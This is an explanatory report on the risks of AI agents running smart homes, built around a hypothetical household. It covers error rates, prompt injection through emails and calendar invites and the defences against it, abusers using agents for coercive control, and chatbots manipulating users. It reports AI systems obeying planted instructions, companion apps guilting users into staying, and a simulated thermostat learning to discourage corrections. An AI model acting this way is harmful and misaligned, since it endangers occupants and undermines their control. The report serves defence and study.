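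All these tests start from a request, whereas *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice trouble that nobody has mentioned, such as a door left unlocked while everyone is out, a tap that has run for hours, or a humidifier running while the air gets drier. Its 4,400 samples, half of them normal, were either snapshots of 62 devices or long sequences of events. On snapshots, GPT-5 raised false alarms for 5.5% of normal homes and missed 31% of the abnormal ones. If it checked Ana's house once an hour with that false-alarm rate, it would raise more than one false alarm a day.

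On sequences, the best F1 score was 67.6%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrongly flagged 78% of the normal samples. An alarm that flagged every sample would have scored 66.7%. Newer models may do better, but on these results a household shouldn't let an agent replace a smoke detector or a leak sensor. Agents were no better at handling problems that had already started. On 25 cases such as power cuts, cloud outages and sensors that disagree, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez found that no model reached an F1 score of 50%.

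### What a small error rate adds up to

An agent that got 99% of its actions right in everyday use would be far more reliable than any of these averages. If it carried out 40 actions a day in a house, it would still get an average of 0.4 wrong each day, or about 146 a year. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates, and its last column assumes that two of the 40 daily actions involve a lock.

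| Accuracy | Wrong actions a day | Wrong actions a year | Wrong lock actions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 6 | 2,190 | 110 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 146 | 7 |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 15 | fewer than 1 |

Most of the 146 wrong actions will involve the wrong lamp, a mistake someone corrects in seconds. The seven that involve a lock are the reason to block some actions altogether, because no plausible improvement in the model would eliminate them.

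The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors cluster. An agent that mistakes the lamp outside Chloe's room for "Chloe's lamp" will probably do so every evening, which is annoying but easy to spot. A mistake in a rule is worse because the agent makes it once and the platform then repeats it every night, so one badly timed rule produces 365 wrong actions a year.

People also make mistakes at home. If Ana forgets to lock the door one night in twenty, an agent that locks it 99 nights out of 100 improves her security. This doesn't justify letting the agent unlock the door, because it could do so by mistake at 3 am, a risk she didn't have before.

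### Sounds and text that nobody meant as commands

An agent with a microphone or camera picks up much that isn't addressed to it, such as dialogue from a television or a phone call in the next room. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PromptShield Home*, filmed 17 short scenes of this type in a home. The right response was to leave the device alone in 14 scenes and to act in the other three, including one in which somebody had really fallen.

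The models they tested tended to err by not acting. In most set-ups they carried out none of the three actions they should have, and every set-up missed the fall. The most accurate set-up blocked all 17 actions, which was right in 14 cases, for a score of 82%. Giving a model a written transcript of the sound made it less safe, and it acted wrongly in four of those 14 cases. For comparison, the researchers concluded that simple detectors (wake words, body poses, keywords on a screen) would have acted in all 17 cases.

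Seventeen scenes are too few to estimate rates, and the test used only open models that fit on a single powerful graphics card. The result is still a reason not to judge a home agent by accuracy alone, since a system that never acts can score very well. The researchers suggest letting a physical sensor detect the fall and using the model only to filter out false alarms.

### Why reading and acting are dangerous together

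Television dialogue such as "turn off the lights" can trigger an agent by accident, but in a prompt injection somebody plants the instruction on purpose. An agent may obey an instruction planted in an email because its language model receives the user's request and the email's contents in one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them. An ordinary mail program would only display the instruction.

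If one agent is connected to both Ana's inbox and her house, anybody who can email her can try to influence her heating. The danger is smaller with an agent that only runs the lights, because it reads little that a stranger could have written, or one that only summarises mail, because it can't control anything in the house. People want the connection because it lets the agent warm the house before the arrival time in their calendar. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a set of tests for agents that work across several devices, already includes tasks in which a phone app or a file on a computer determines what a home device should do.

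Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) reported in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that planted text had made Google's Gemini assistant operate devices in a home.

They rated the danger with a method adapted from car security. They scored each threat's harm by its worst effect on the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy. A boiler that switches on counts as moderate harm, and an opened window as severe, because a burglar could get in. They scored likelihood by averaging six factors, including the skill and equipment an attacker needs. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. The scale measures how easy and how harmful an attack would be, but not how many people attempt one. The researchers say the industry is calm partly because such attacks are rare outside research.

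Nassi and colleagues told Google about the techniques in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare fixes. In June it called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on their own accounts. Google added more requests for confirmation, stricter handling of web links and software that looks for planted instructions. Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) reports that the confirmations cover controlling devices. After the fixes, Nassi and colleagues lowered their risk ratings to between very low and medium. On their scale a severe harm drops to medium only when the attack becomes unlikely, so the lower rating assumes that the fixes keep working against people who know about them.

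Some later evidence makes that assumption doubtful. In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported that planted text could still make Gemini disclose a user's private meetings, and Google blocked that method too. Google's ban on outside agents unlocking doors doesn't depend on that assumption.

### Defences and what they cost

One defence is a detector that scans incoming text for planted instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues measured one in *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of tests in which agents handle email, banking and travel while some of the material contains planted instructions. Without a defence, an agent running on GPT-4o finished about 69% of its ordinary tasks, and about 58% of attacks succeeded. The detector cut successful attacks to about 8%, but it also cut finished tasks to about 41% because it treated harmless text as hostile.

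The 8% may be optimistic, since the attackers in such tests usually don't adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere let attackers adapt to 12 published defences, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the 12 had let through almost no attacks in their original tests. A household is therefore safer if its protection holds even when planted text misleads the model.

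One way to do this is to separate reading from acting by using two models. One takes Ana's requests and can use the device tools, but never sees her mail. The other reads the mail but has no tools, and it may return only a value in a fixed form, such as a time or a yes or no. An instruction in the mail then reaches only the model that can't act on it.

A design called CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also tracks where each piece of information came from. Suppose Ana asks the agent to warm the living room half an hour before her sister arrives, and the arrival time is in an email. The system handles this in four steps:

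1. The planning model sees only Ana's request and writes a short program. It finds the sister's latest email, gets the arrival time, subtracts 30 minutes and schedules the living-room thermostat for 20 degrees.
2. The reading model receives the email and returns a time.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its origin. The room and the temperature come from Ana, and the time comes from an email.
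4. Before a command leaves for the platform, the software checks the labels against a written policy. The policy might allow an email to supply a time but never a device or a door code.

If the email also contains a hidden instruction about the hallway camera, the camera is unaffected because the program has no step that touches it and the reading model can't add one. The attacker can still supply a false time, so the house may heat up needlessly at 3 am. Limits on the temperature and the number of changes keep that harm small.

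In AgentDojo's tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with a guarantee that planted text couldn't make the agent break the policy, compared with 84% for a system without any defence. A typical task needed nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and companies charge for. Some requests also stop working. If Ana says "do whatever my sister's email asks", the planning model can't write the program, because the steps are in the email it isn't allowed to read. Somebody also has to write the policies, and most households won't, so their protection would depend on the platform's default policy.

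A simpler rule is to revoke the agent's device access once it has read outside text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that once an agent has taken in untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any action with consequences. The agent could start each conversation with the heating and lighting tools, and the platform would withdraw them as soon as the agent opened an email or a web page. Ana would start a new conversation to get them back.

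Part of the mechanism already exists. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave their agent a temporary access token that an authorised user could cancel from the Home Assistant settings, and software could cancel a token in the same way. But the agent's memory also has to count as outside text, because planted text that enters its long-term memory can return in a later conversation, after the agent has regained its tools. Nassi and colleagues list this as a separate class of threat.

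Nobody seems to have measured how well revoking an agent's tools works in a home. The closest test is the AgentDojo benchmark, where the agent chose the tools it needed before reading any outside data and lost access to the rest. Attacks succeeded only about 7% of the time, and the agent finished about as many ordinary tasks as before. The method fails when the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases. For example, an agent that needs the thermostat for a resident's request could still follow planted instructions to misuse it.

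The last defence is to require a person's approval, as Google now does for some actions. This protects a household only if people read each request before approving it, so the number of requests matters. In Zhang and colleagues' 17 scenes, a model that listened to sound directly asked for help in 14 to 17, depending on its prompt. When they repeated the test, the model changed its answer in 16 of the 17, so its frequent questions weren't evidence of careful judgement.

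For Ana's house, it makes sense to combine these defences by separating reading from acting for everyday requests that use mail or calendars, and asking for her approval only for the few actions she would regret. The detector can stay on as an extra safeguard, as long as nothing important depends on it.

### Why shared homes are more exposed

If Ana lived alone, an attacker would have to send the planted instructions to her. Because she lives with Ben, the agent may read both their inboxes and a family calendar, so a message to either of them could carry the instructions. Ana's caution with her own mail doesn't protect her from messages sent to Ben, who may have connected his account months ago and forgotten about it.

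More people can also put words in front of the agent without an account. Relatives add events to the calendar, Chloe's friends cast videos to the living-room television, and a guest may leave a note in view of the kitchen camera. Nearly all of this is innocent, but the more visitors a house has, the harder it is to keep track of who could have written a particular line.

The agent is also worse than people at recognising whom it is dealing with. In Jung and colleagues' test, requests such as "turn off the AC in my room" required the agent to recognise the speaker and look up which room was theirs. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 57.3% of these, compared with 80.4% for people. Older models that failed often hadn't looked up anything about the speaker, and some then acted on the room where the person was standing. This mistake can't occur in a one-person flat, where every room is the speaker's.

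The person harmed may never have used the agent. If planted text makes the agent turn off the heating on a weekend when Ana and Ben are away, Chloe gets cold. She can't see the conversation or the log, and she has no reason to suspect an email sent to someone else. Nassi and colleagues' ratings don't cover her either, because they score harm to the assistant's user. Ana can switch the heating back on from her phone, so for her this would count as a minor disruption.

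Defences against planted text can also block reasonable requests from residents without accounts on the home system. Suppose Chloe, one such resident, writes "Mum visiting Sunday, please warm the hall" in the shared calendar. The software treats her entry as outside text asking for a device action, which the defences are designed to stop. Trusting every calendar entry would let her request through, but also any stranger's. The household could instead let entries from Chloe's own calendar account change the hall temperature within the normal range, and nothing else.

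## One occupant using the agent against another

Defences against planted text keep the agent following the account holder's wishes, so they don't help when the account holder causes the harm. Suppose Ana asks the agent every evening when Ben came home, who was with him and how long they stayed. Nobody has tricked the agent, and each question resembles Google's sample questions.

The harm to Ben comes from the repetition, and from what happens when Ana dislikes an answer. Research on domestic violence used to count violent incidents. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) explain in *Same violence, different answer* that the sociologist Evan Stark shifted attention in 2007 to the pattern of domination around those incidents, known as coercive control. A partner can exert it without hitting anybody. Coercive control differs from an ordinary argument about the thermostat because one partner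 is afraid to disagree.

### Why ordinary security fails

Passwords, updates and encryption keep strangers away from a home's devices, but an abusive partner has often bought the devices, set up the accounts and chosen the passwords, and lives close enough to pick up the other person's phone. In 2018, Diana Freed and colleagues named this attacker a "UI-bound adversary", meaning a signed-in user who does harm through a product's ordinary screens. Security software has no break-in to detect.

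Engineers usually look for weaknesses through threat modelling, which means listing and ranking the ways someone could attack a system. Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025) argue in *Threat Me Right* that existing methods concentrate on technical systems and are less suited to threats between people. They propose a framework called HARMS and apply it to smart speakers.

Changing a password or resetting a device, the usual advice after an account or device is compromised, may alert the abuser, destroy evidence or provoke an escalation, according to *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026).

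### What researchers have found in real homes

Few cases of abuse through connected devices reach the authorities, and nobody keeps an archive of them, so Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues searched the web for cases for *Abuse Vectors* (2023). They ran 25,000 Google queries in October 2021, collected 70,399 pages and examined 320 closely, of which 162 described people using smart devices to spy on or harass somebody they knew. The pages included news reports, forum posts by victims and by abusers, and advertisements for spying equipment.

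The study found 32 types of device. Seven were made for covert spying, and the rest were mostly ordinary products such as thermostats, lights, doorbells and baby monitors. About three-quarters of the pages concerned intimate partners, but some concerned roommates, relatives or hired workers, including people in Chloe's and Dev's positions. The most common tactic was watching someone by camera, which appeared on 94 pages. Other abusers tracked when somebody entered or left, changed the temperature, played loud music at night or locked a person out. The study sorts the abuse into four patterns.

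| Pattern | What happens | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert spying | The victim doesn't know the device is there | A hidden camera | Tools that find hidden devices |
| Unauthorized access | The abuser uses a device they should no longer control | A former partner still changes the thermostat | Easier ways to end access |
| Repurposing | An owner misuses a secondary function | Listening in through a speaker's intercom | Makers closing the gap or announcing the use |
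| Intended use | An owner uses the device's main function to do harm | Turning the heating down on someone at home | No simple fix, because the device is working as designed |

A home agent's main functions are searching the home's history and operating its devices, so most abuse through one would involve using it as intended.

Web pages can't show how common these tactics are. Some described only what an abuser could do, and Stephenson and colleagues kept those that seemed plausible. To check their coverage, they repeated the search on DuckDuckGo and found only one new tactic in 56 more relevant pages.

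*It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews in which three survivors and 17 people who support victims described 39 cases. In one, flickering lights kept a woman awake and swings in temperature raised her energy bill. In another, an abuser learned from a smart speaker when his partner would be at the grocery store, then confronted her there. The title quotes a survivor describing the combined effect of the cameras, the garage door and the alarm system, which together alerted a partner, though not the police, to every arrival and departure.

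Most of the 20 people interviewed were white women in the American Midwest, and 17 of the 20 spoke about other people's cases. The interviews ended in April 2023, before language models could run a home, so they don't cover abuse through AI agents.

### What Refuge's figures count

The most quoted British numbers come from Refuge, the UK's largest specialist domestic abuse charity. Its team for technology-facilitated and economic abuse received 829 referrals in 2025, up 62% from 512 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Abuse involving smartwatches and rings rising at ‘alarming’ rate, charity warns*. That number covers the whole year, although The News International's *Abusers increasingly use AI and smart devices to control victims, charity warns* conflates it with a record final quarter. A team member told WAVE's *Technology-Facilitated Violence Against Women and Girls* that October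 to December brought the team's highest referral rate so far, but gave no number. Refuge later counted 967 referrals from April 2025 to March 2026, up from 542 in the previous twelve months.

These figures count referrals to one team at one charity, not smart homes. The team also handles financial abuse, which 414 of the 967 reported. Its head, Emma Pickering, told The Independent that most of the reports she receives involve watches, rings and other wearable devices, with locks and heating among the rest. Professionals have also become better at recognising this kind of abuse, which raises referrals even if the abuse itself doesn't increase. But the count misses everyone who never sought help or never suspected that the thermostat was being used against them. The figures show fast-growing demand for the team's help, but nobody can work out from them how many homes have an abuser controlling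 the devices.

### What an agent changes

The abusers in these studies seldom needed much technical skill, so an agent mainly saves them time. As with Dev's breaks, Ana can now ask one question instead of skimming the clips and the door log.

Ana can also track Ben without asking the agent each time. She can instruct it to report whenever he goes out, or set up a routine that runs when a camera detects him, and both work while she is asleep or in a meeting.

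Summaries add interpretation. "Ben had a visitor for two hours and closed the blinds" may be accurate in every detail and still suggest something that did not happen. In *Chapter One*, a survivor, jessmaeve, describes how a partner ran everyday AI tools on transcripts, and how the results reinforced his suspicion and gave him a script for controlling her. This is a single account and involves no home devices, but it shows why a fluent summary can be dangerous to give someone who is already suspicious.

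The agent also gives an abuser an excuse. The web pages Stephenson and colleagues studied include accounts of people who repeatedly disturbed the home and then insisted that the victim was forgetful or imagining things. If Ana has the agent turn on the bedroom lights at 3 am, she can say the AI made a mistake. Agents make enough mistakes for this to be believable, and Ben can't check without a record of who gave the instruction. Pickering told The Independent that an abuser once had to be in the house to change the heating, but can now do it from another country.

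Nobody has yet counted cases of one occupant using a home agent against another. The closest evidence is from a London conference in May 2026, where speakers described abusers using fridges with cameras and AI to monitor what their partners ate, according to LBC's *Smart fridges, glasses and Bluetooth speakers used to abuse women*.

### Whether models refuse

A model could decline to help. Kim and colleagues (2026) studied AI-facilitated coercive control through speculative scenarios and direct conversations with popular AI systems, and showed that the systems were vulnerable to this misuse. Lyu and colleagues group that work with other studies of how an abuser can steer chatbots past their safeguards. Such scenarios show what is possible, but they don't measure how many abusers have tried it.

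Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) name this risk and provide a test for it in *Agentic Relationship Harm*. Their term covers an agent's help with manipulating another person, for instance by making them dependent, isolating them or keeping up a false identity. The person at risk never talks to the agent, so a filter that checks only for toxic replies to the user misses the harm. The right response also depends on who is asking. An agent should refuse to help someone isolate a partner, but it should help someone who fears that a partner is isolating them.

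The researchers wrote 110 requests, half from a manipulator's side and half from a target's. They tested these on an agent with simulated tools, running on Llama 3.2, a small model that works on a home computer. They compared the plain agent with one that had a general safety instruction and one whose answers passed through a filter designed for relationship harm. The filter scores each finished answer and replaces it with a safer one if it would help a manipulator. Compared with the general instruction, the filter raised refusals by about 34 percentage points and protective answers to targets by about 39. The automated judge found no harmful answers from the agent with the filter.

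That last result is weaker than it looks because the filter used the judge's own scores to decide what to block. An answer the judge misread as safe would have passed both the filter and the test. The model was also weak by 2026 standards, and the requests concerned messages and relationships rather than locks or cameras. The test does support checking for this harm separately, since many failures remained after a general instruction to be safe.

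Larger models have a related weakness. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested six chatbots with 1,600 requests each for a message justifying digital abuse such as tracking. Four refused fewer than 1% of the requests. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most, but they complied more often when the target was a wife or girlfriend than when she was a stranger. In pairs of requests that differed only in the target, compliance was 4.4 times as common for a partner in one model and 10.8 times in the other. The researchers drew those pairs mostly from scenarios that had already produced failures, so the ratios exaggerate what an ordinary user would see. The difference still matters for a home agent, because nearly everyone in a home is a partner or a relative.

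Newer models will probably refuse more of the blatant requests, but it is harder to prevent Ana from misusing the agent through ordinary ones. "Lock the front door" and "Who's home?" are requests the agent is meant to handle. To detect a pattern of abuse, the model would have to keep a long record of her requests and judge her motives from it, and she could still switch to another agent or use the app. Refusals will therefore mainly stop abusers who state their purpose, such as by asking for reports on a partner that the partner mustn't know about.

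Preventing confinement requires a limit that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A lock that always opens by hand from the inside can't trap Ben, whatever the agent concludes about Ana. It can still shut him out, so he also needs a key that works without the platform. Emergency equipment needs the same kind of limit. Refuge warns that abusers can manipulate telecare systems and personal alarms to stop someone from seeking help, so an agent acting for one occupant should not be able to silence another's alarm.

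### Making surveillance visible

Stephenson and colleagues' interviews show how little users can learn from a device about its misuse. One survivor suspected that a partner was watching through the doorbell camera. The doorbell logged live viewing but didn't name the viewer, and anyone with access could delete entries. The partner denied having the app until the survivor found his phone listed in the settings.

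Lights and sounds can alert an occupant while someone is watching, but not if the device is in another room or the administrator has muted it. Head Topics' *Tech Abuse*, a news summary, reports that researchers at University College London found systems whose light came on only during live viewing and which kept no trace afterwards. An agent makes this problem worse because it mostly reads stored clips, written descriptions and door logs. Such a light would stay off while the agent summarised Ben's whole day. The signal also has to cover searches of past records, and a thermostat should show on its own display when someone has changed it remotely and whose account they used.

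Ben would still be under surveillance even if the signal worked perfectly. Many abusers want their partners to know they are being watched, because knowing it is enough to make a person cancel a visit or stay home. A platform could go further and forbid secret monitoring of adults. The agent would then report on Ben's movements only if he had agreed to it and received the same reports.

The rule would stop the most secretive kind of spying and give the agent a clear reason to refuse. But Ben may agree because he is afraid to say no. Families also buy cameras to watch a toddler or a dog, and a camera pointed at the toddler also films whoever is looking after her. Fully enforcing the rule would require the software to recognise every adult in the picture, which would add more face recognition to a house that already has too much.

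### Sharing control, and leaving

Stephenson and colleagues suggest instead that anyone living in a home should be able to control any device that can watch or control the home, and that anyone who has moved out should not, with exceptions for children and guests. In Ana's house, that would make Ben an administrator too. He could see every account and connected agent and turn off a camera without asking.

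On many systems one administrator can remove another, so Ana could undo this in a minute. Requiring both to agree to every change would be worse, because Ana could then stop Ben from turning anything off. A better rule would require every adult who lives in the home to agree before monitoring of a shared room starts, but let any one of them stop it. This rule works less well when the danger comes from outside. If Ben's violent former partner has a key, they could frighten one of the adults into switching off a camera.

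Equal access also lets an abuser see more. If Chloe becomes an administrator so that she can check on Ana, she can also read about Ben. If Ben is an abuser, being an administrator does not protect her from him. The people who share control should therefore share the settings and the list of who has access, but each person's history should be visible only to that person.

Every adult should also be able to leave the system, and leaving has to end any recording that identifies them. If Ben removed only his voice profile, his phone and his calendar, the hallway camera would still film him. Leaving also has to be safe. About half the participants in the interviews said that an abuser may notice any change and that the response can be dangerous. Some survivors decided to live with the surveillance for that reason. A button for leaving that also emails the administrator would put Ben at risk.

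### Cutting off access after a separation

After a couple separates, the partner who gives up the house key often still has access through the app. One survivor in the interviews lived in the formerly shared home, but the doorbell ran on the ex-partner's account. Amazon, which owns the doorbell's maker, Ring, said it couldn't unlink that account without the ex-partner's password. In a web search, Stephenson and colleagues found the case of a man who changed his doorbell password twice, but his former partner could still get in. In another case, an abuser had taken over a thermostat, and a judge obtained the code at a restraining order hearing.

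ITPro's *How tech traps domestic abuse victims* reports cases in which abusers left equipment on the home network so that they could get back in later. An agent adds more to check for, because it has its own connection to the platform and may have written automations that keep running after its owner leaves. Changing only the password may leave all of these in place.

A platform could offer one action that saves a copy of the evidence and then removes all of a person's accounts, agents, automations and door codes. The difficulty is deciding who may use it. If any resident can, an abuser can use it first and lock the victim out of the heating controls. If the company requires a lease or a court order, someone who has just fled may have neither.

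An interim measure could avoid choosing between occupants by letting any adult in the home suspend all remote access, for everybody, for two weeks. The lights, locks and thermostat would still work by hand. An abuser who triggered the suspension would gain almost nothing, since it gives nobody new powers. It would also stop doorbell camera alerts, which matter to someone expecting an unwelcome visit, so the camera should keep recording to storage inside the house. No large platform appears to offer such a suspension. It would not protect someone who still lives with their abuser, because an abuser in the same room doesn't need remote access.

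### Whether the agent should warn the victim

Suppose Ana asks about Ben so often and in such detail that the agent's model classes her questions as a sign of control. There is a good case for the agent telling Ben. He can't protect himself from something he doesn't know about, and several people in the interviews discovered the surveillance only by accident, for instance when a hidden camera's low-battery light came on. A landlord who learned that one tenant was spying on another through the building's cameras would be wrong to keep quiet.

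However the agent tells Ben, Ana may find out too, because anyone in the room can hear the speaker and she may read his phone. If she learns that the agent has exposed her, she may blame him, and the agent can't protect him that evening. A trained adviser would first ask where he is, whether he has somewhere to go and who else has his password.

The model will also often be wrong. No one has tested how well models detect controlling behaviour in a home's records. When spotting household faults, GPT-5 missed 31% and raised false alarms in 5.5% of normal homes. Suppose a model detected controlling behaviour equally well, and one home in 50 had an occupant who controlled another through the system. Among 1,000 homes, it would warn correctly in about 14 and wrongly in about 54, so about four warnings in five would accuse an innocent person. A better model would make a smaller share of false accusations,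 but they would remain numerous because abuse is much less common than worry, forgetfulness and jealousy.

An agent that mistakes a victim for an abuser could alert the real abuser, which would be worse than a false accusation. A frightened person may check the door camera many times a day to learn when an abuser is coming home. In the records, that looks like obsessive tracking, and a warning would go to the abuser. Even neutral notices can do harm. One survivor turned off the home alarm's notifications when leaving, so that the partner would take longer to notice. An agent that reported every change of settings to every adult would have alerted the partner.

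For these reasons the agent shouldn't send accusations. A routine statement is safer if it goes to every adult on the same date each month, whatever has happened. It would list the accounts and agents that have access, what each can see, and how to get independent help. Because the date is fixed, Ana has no reason to think that Ben asked for it. The statement should leave out who looked at what, since that would show Ana that Ben had been checking. It won't reach Ben if Ana controls his post and phone, and it is a weaker signal than a direct warning.

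If Ben asks the agent whether anyone can see when he comes home, it should truthfully describe the system's settings, but it shouldn't claim to know Ana's intentions. It should also tell him that others may be able to read the conversation. Stephenson and colleagues found that one woman had searched her speaker's command history for evidence against her partner.

An immediate threat to life is the strongest case for an exception. If someone in the house asks for help because a partner is attacking them, the agent should help them reach the emergency services, regardless of who owns the account.

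### What happens when survivors ask a chatbot

Many people who suspect abuse will ask an AI for advice before they speak to an expert. Only three clinics in the United States, in New York, Seattle and Madison, specialise in technology abuse, according to *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested how good the AI advice is.

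The researchers collected questions from published interviews, Reddit and Quora, and chose 193 covering 17 types of abuse. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, and two chatbots built for people facing partner violence, Ruth and Aimee. The prompts told the models to put survivors' safety first. Experts then judged whether the answers were accurate, complete, safe and possible for a person to act on.

Evaluators found 81% of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or ineffective, and 60% left out an important safety warning. Several answers recommended a virtual private network, which hides internet traffic from outsiders, to people worried about spyware on their own phones. Another 114 people who had experienced such abuse rated how easy the advice would be to follow. Some found it overwhelmingly long or too expensive to follow. Others noticed that it ignored the chance that the abuser would escalate.

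Each question in the test got one answer with no follow-up, whereas in a real conversation a chatbot could ask whether the abuser lives in the home. The general models are also well over a year old, but more recent evidence suggests that some of the problem persists. Tabassum and colleagues compared chatbots, web pages and Reddit discussions on 2,797 questions from a decade of posts on a forum about stalking. In the sample they checked by hand, 19.6% of chatbot answers contained damaging guidance, compared with 17.3% of web pages and 13.3% of Reddit discussions, so telling people to search the web instead would not solve the problem. Every chatbot, including two made for survivors, sometimes ignored the risk of escalation.

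A victim may also ask for help giving in to an abuser's demands. Lyu and colleagues wrote a scenario in which a woman asks for a letter apologising to a boyfriend who wants to track her phone, and sent it to seven models in nine languages in June 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 always refused to write the letter and nearly always described the tracking as controlling. Across all seven models, the refusal rate was 79% in English but 43% in Chinese, so a victim's protection can depend on the language she uses.

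In the study, a refusal counts as the protective answer. That is reasonable if the woman hasn't yet recognised that she is being controlled, but less clearly so if she knows and has decided that an apology will get her safely through the night. The researchers did not formally consult survivors. A good reply would probably point out the controlling behaviour, ask whether she is safe and leave the choice with her.

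A home agent may also be running on the abuser's account. If Ana can open the chat history, long advice about cameras and passwords could do Ben more harm than a short answer. The safest reply gives him the number of a specialist service and suggests that he call from a phone and a place that Ana can't check. It should also advise him not to change any settings until he has spoken to someone there.

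## Agents that manipulate occupants and agents that guard against manipulation

Like a controlling partner, the company that sells a home agent, a shop that pays that company, or an energy supplier may want to use the agent to influence what Ana does, and it speaks to her every day. An agent could also warn her when a caller or another chatbot is misleading her. Researchers have tested both kinds of influence, though mostly in text chats and hardly ever in homes.

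### Four kinds of influence

Suppose Ana's living room is at 22 degrees and the agent's instructions favour 20. The agent informs her if it correctly tells her that 22 will add about 30 pounds to this month's bill and says nothing more. It persuades her if it argues openly for 20, perhaps by reminding her that she wanted to save for a holiday, which is a reason she can check and reject.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's 2008 book *Nudge* defines a nudge, roughly, as a change to the circumstances of a choice that doesn't remove an option or make one much more expensive. An agent nudges Ana if it sets the thermostat back to 20 every evening but lets her turn it up. It manipulates her if it falsely warns that the boiler may fail above 20, or if it waits until she is exhausted and then suggests that Chloe thinks she is wasteful.

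Nudges are the hardest kind of influence to judge. A default evening temperature of 20°C does little harm if occupants know about it and can change it with one touch. The same default is manipulative if nobody told them about it or if raising the temperature takes four menus, because it then works by keeping them ignorant or wearing them down.

People also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Writers on "dark patterns", the tricks websites use to push people into choices against their interests, have usually assumed that the designer intended to manipulate. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) drops that condition for chatbots, because a model can pick up flattery or false confidence in training without anybody planning it. This approach suits homes better, because if an agent frightens Ana into accepting a colder house, she is just as cold whether a marketing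 department planned the message or the model learned it by accident.

### The channels open to a home agent

The most obvious way an agent can manipulate occupants is through what it says. In one scenario from Shi and colleagues, the owner of new smart bedroom lights asks which colour will help them fall asleep. In the neutral reply, the agent recommends warm colours and offers to set the lights. The manipulative reply gives the same advice but adds two lamps for sale, at about 130 and 20 dollars, even though the owner's lights can already do the job.

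An agent can steer people just as well by leaving information out. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) scripted a travel chatbot to describe its favoured hotel in two or three warm sentences and the alternative in exactly one plain sentence. A home agent could likewise describe its maker's paid heating plan warmly and barely mention the free schedule.

An agent can manipulate occupants more subtly through timing and defaults. A home agent can often tell when somebody is alone, has just come in or is about to go to bed, and occupants will probably approve a request to "optimise" the heating more quickly at 11 pm than at noon. The agent can also avoid asking by applying its preferred setting unless somebody objects.

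A chatbot on a website can't use the last channel, the light, warmth and sound of the room. *Sasha* (2023) describes a language-model agent that switched off the reading lamp and the television and played ambient music when a participant said, "I'm going to relax now." The participant had wanted the television on. That agent had only guessed wrong, but another could do the same things to get Ben off the sofa, and he would probably assume it had guessed wrong too.

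### Whose interest the steering serves

A device maker gains when people use its products more, buy its subscriptions and share more data. Its agent might mention after every missed delivery that the more expensive plan would have recorded the courier. Sellers can also pay the maker to have the agent encourage purchases.

An energy company's interest is more mixed. Using less heating or cooling at peak times can prevent power cuts, which helps everybody, but it also saves the company money while the household bears the discomfort. In June 2021 the Houston television station KHOU reported that some Texans had found their thermostats turned up remotely during a heatwave. They had joined a programme that entered them in a sweepstakes in return for this control. The people who enrolled had consented in some sense, but anyone else in those houses had to put up with the heat and got no sweepstakes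 entry in return.

An agent whose goal is slightly wrong can also steer people in ways that benefit nobody. *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior* (Suman, Etemad and Rivest, 2021) describes a simulated home that learns which temperature and humidity its occupant wants. The system lost a point whenever the simulated occupant corrected a setting. An occupant like the one it had trained on needed 11 steps instead of 21 to get comfortable. An occupant with different preferences and motives needed 36 steps instead of 26 and began abandoning activities halfway through. In some runs with two occupants, the pair changed what they did and when, so that their preferred temperatures clashed less.

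No one had told the system to change anybody's habits, but a system that treats corrections as failures also scores well when people stop bothering to correct it. Real thermostats that learn from their users could have the same fault, and a household that had given up on correcting the thermostat would look satisfied in the data.

### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

The best evidence that commercial AI manipulates people comes from companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six of them. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two people coded the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used a manipulative tactic, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?"), hinting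 that the user would miss something, or pretending to physically hold them back. The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz.

The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. One app can't prove that the business model explains the difference, but it shows that a companion app can let people leave.

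To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Curiosity explained much of this effect and enjoyment explained none. Pleading and coercive replies also kept people longer. Anger explained part of the increase in messages, though not the extra time, and many people replied out of politeness. In a follow-up, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one.

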